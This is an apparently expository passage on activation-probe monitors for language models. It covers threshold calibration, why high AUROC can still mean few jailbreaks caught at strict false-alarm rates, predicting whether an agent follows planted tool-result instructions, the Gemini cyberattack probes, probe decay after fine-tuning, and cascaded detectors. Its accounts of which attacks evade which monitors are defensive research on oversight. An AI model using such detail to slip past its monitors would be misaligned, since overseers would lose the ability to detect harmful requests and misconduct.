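The same arithmetic applies when a single probe runs several times. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt. Over ten independent attempts at a harmless task, it raises at least one alarm 40% of the time. Operators therefore have to decide whether their limit on false alarms applies to a message, a conversation or a whole task.

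Strict thresholds also require a lot of harmless data. Suppose the operators set the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most α, they need

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The guarantee holds only if the cases come from the same kind of traffic as the deployment.

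### From AUROC to alarms

If bad and harmless cases both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the share of bad cases that a monitor catches at false-alarm rate α is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(α))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 then corresponds to catching 50% of bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, as in the example above. Catching 90% would take an AUROC of about 0.995.

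Real detectors can do much worse than this formula predicts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. For one attack family on Llama-3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.918, from which the formula predicts that it would catch 63% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught only 0.2%, because nearly all of these attacks scored lower than the highest-scoring 5% of harmless prompts.

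With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average in any of the four models tested, even though average AUROC reached 0.962.

The thresholds transferred poorly to prompts from real users. When Tehabsim and colleagues set them to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, MTK flagged 12 to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, and an ordinary linear probe flagged 12 to 20%. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rates back to about 5%, but the linear probe's average detection rate on Llama-2 then fell from 95% to 71%. The 95% had depended partly on a threshold that caused more false alarms in real use than the 5% measured on the curated set.

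Gao found similar problems with agents. In one test, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the monitor had to predict from the agent's activations whether it would follow that instruction. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms from safe attempts to at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once.

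Two other monitors in the same test raised too many false alarms. Gao set their thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. The test is small, and it treats ten attempts as one case, which makes false alarms more likely than in a system that tries each task once. In another setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. That was too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm limit, so the monitor raised no alarms despite an AUROC of 0.874.

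Comparing probes by AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. When Gao trained a refusal predictor to perform well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% false-alarm limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The result is exploratory because Gao had already inspected the test data. A similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse.

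### Monitors for requests and situations

Some monitors look for risky situations instead of misconduct by the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, call an interaction high-stakes if the model's output could lead to significant harm, for example when a user asks for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write high- and low-stakes messages in many tones and styles, and trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for these messages. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and requests that involve tools.

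The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets, none of which were used in training. This is strong evidence of transfer, since the topics, formats and source of the text all differed from the training data. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier.

The test was also easier than deployment would be. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers removed cases it classed as ambiguous. Manual checks mostly confirmed its labels. In hand-written examples, a single word could cause the probe to err. It flagged a message about leaving by the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

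As few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment domain noticeably improved the probes. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data was still useful when 256 real examples were available.

Probes for malicious requests have transferred less well. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same two sets. They report that it fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on a different set of harmless instructions and by 56 to 99 points on two other sets of harmful requests. The probes therefore let through most of the harmful requests in those two sets.

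To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly. On data from the original sets, a simple classifier based on short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes.

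These results show that the probes relied on phrasing, but they don't show that the models lack a general representation of harmfulness. In the main transfer test, the harmless training examples were instructions and the harmful ones were mostly questions, so a probe could partly separate them by form. Low accuracy on a set that contains only harmful requests could also come from a bad threshold rather than a bad direction. Probes trained on far more datasets did better, as in *Latent Undertow*.

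In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tried to improve such probes by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it. They read the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the added text, so the model's reply to the user doesn't change. The table gives the average share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate across nine datasets, each left out of training in turn.

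| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| Classify as A or B | 22% | 35% | 34% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 51% | 42% | 35% |

AUROC rose by up to about 4 points, and the meaningless labels A and B raised it about as much as the real labels did. The real labels mattered mainly at the strict threshold, and only in Llama and Gemma.

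In Gemma, the directions for malicious prompts from different sources had an average cosine of only 0.18 without an added instruction and 0.90 with a classification instruction. A difference-of-means direction computed from all but one source separated the remaining source's malicious prompts from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with it. Irrelevant added text also improved this transfer, so the request to classify can't be the whole cause. In the other two models, the directions transferred well even without added text. Whether malicious prompts appear to share a direction may therefore depend on the token at which researchers measure it. Poulis and colleagues found something similar when they added a question to plain statements.

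### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed account of probes built for a deployed product. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because legitimate security work and even ordinary programming can resemble an attack. Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs, but some real inputs contain close to a million tokens.

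| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Attacks missed over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
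| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 and the other 999,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless input. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but a million slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh a hundred very relevant ones.

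A MultiMax probe has several scoring directions, and for each one it keeps only the highest-scoring token. This stops the other tokens from diluting a high score, but it also gives a long harmless input many more chances to score high. One version with twenty directions flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens,

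v̄_t = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summed over j = t − 9, …, t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ its weight, and then takes the highest of these averages. A single odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm, and distant harmless text can't hide an attack. An attention probe trained on long inputs did about as well, but its training cost 22 times as much.

Even with its better architecture, the rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although all the probes had been trained on such attacks. No detector was best on every kind of input. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

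They set each threshold by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, one missed attack still counts as much as 1,000 false alarms if 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are bad.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the rolling-window probe with the prompted classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Flash. When it sent about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone. The combination could also match or beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. These results are uncertain enough that the ranking of the best systems could change. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

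### When the model changes

Developers often update a model after they have trained a probe on it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

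Quantisation did little harm to the probes. Each type lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests, and no probe fell below 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable monitor. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of tests and made about 14% of the probes unusable. Because AUROC measures ranking, a new threshold alone would not have restored the probes.

The effect depended strongly on the property. These figures cover both kinds of update:

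| Probe | Tests with an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Refusal | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

The high-stakes probe's AUROC barely fell, but the probe caught noticeably fewer cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a routine check of AUROC could easily miss the drop in detection. The "refusal" probe's training data contrast unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them, which makes it closer to a second probe for harmful requests, so its stability is little evidence about refusal itself.

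In most cases, the information was still in the activations. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although regaining half of the lost AUROC or rising above 0.70 was enough to count as repaired. It is unknown whether the repair works as well on much larger models.

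### Choosing a design

A single pooled probe has the advantage of one threshold and one false-alarm rate. The high-stakes results show that it can work across quite different datasets, and training lie detectors on data that break the link between truth and its confounders removed several of their failures. But adding examples of one kind can make a detector worse at others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with examples resembling an attack family that MTK had missed. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family didn't improve, and detection of the others fell from 47% to about 10%. MTK compares prompts with references instead of learning weights, so the trade-off may be different for a trained probe.

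A bank of targeted probes avoids this competition between examples, but each probe needs a stricter threshold to limit the combined false-alarm rate. With ten probes, guaranteeing a combined rate of at most 1% means holding each to 0.1%. Matching the probe to the dataset helped in the deception experiments, but the gain may not make up for the stricter thresholds. Under the normal-distribution formula, the default deception probe's mean AUROC of 0.689 corresponds to catching about 5% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The 0.797 of the best matched probes, chosen with test labels, corresponds to about 3% at 0.1%. If the probes' false alarms overlap heavily, the thresholds can be looser, but then the probes probably detect much the same thing. A bank makes more sense when the properties are few and distinct and each calls for a different response. Even then, it covers only the kinds of case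 its designers foresaw.

Monitors can read activations from the request or from closer to the reply. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared the two in 15 models, using reworded harmful and harmless requests. They set each probe's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused. The models refused 32% of harmful requests. A linear probe that read activations at the end of the request, trained on 2,000 examples of each class, caught 31%, and a comparable classifier that used only the text caught 33%. A simpler detector that reads the activation just before the reply caught 44%.

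That detector mostly tracked the model's own decision to refuse. When two models disagreed about a request, its score tended to match the decision of the model it was reading. Part of its advantage came from refusals that the researchers' list of standard phrases had missed. Of 135 audited replies to harmful requests that were counted as answers under that list, only 13 gave harmful help. The detector is therefore, like a refusal direction, a weak safeguard against requests that the model is willing to answer.

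Monitors have to read the reply to detect some properties, since no one can tell from a request whether the model will lie or make a mistake. Output probabilities may help with this, because some summaries that include them kept their accuracy across answer formats. But probes on replies may need more maintenance than probes on prompts. In a small comparison by Duan, fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.082 for probes on replies and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

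The best-supported design is a probe that uses little compute and passes some cases to a check that uses more. In the example of 1,000,000 conversations, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 could run at a 5% false-alarm rate and catch about 75 of the 100 bad ones. The second check would process about 50,000 conversations. If it catches 90% of the bad conversations it processes and flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system finds about 68 bad conversations with 500 false alarms, so one alarm in eight is real instead of one in 200. These figures assume that the two detectors make independent errors, but in practice the second check may well misclassify some of the same conversations as the probe.

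Which cases a monitor should send from a probe to a language model depends on how common the property is. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the median probe score and averaged the probe's score with the language model's. For some models, this matched the performance of the language model alone with half to a third of the compute, but half of their test cases were high-stakes. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the conversations near the median are almost all harmless, so the monitor should send the highest-scoring ones instead.

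Neither stage is secure against people who adapt their requests to get past it. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't substantially reduce the success of such attacks. A realistic robustness test has to include people or programs that try to evade the whole system, with its thresholds fixed as they would be in deployment. A second check that reads only text may also fail to detect lies when the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal the truth.
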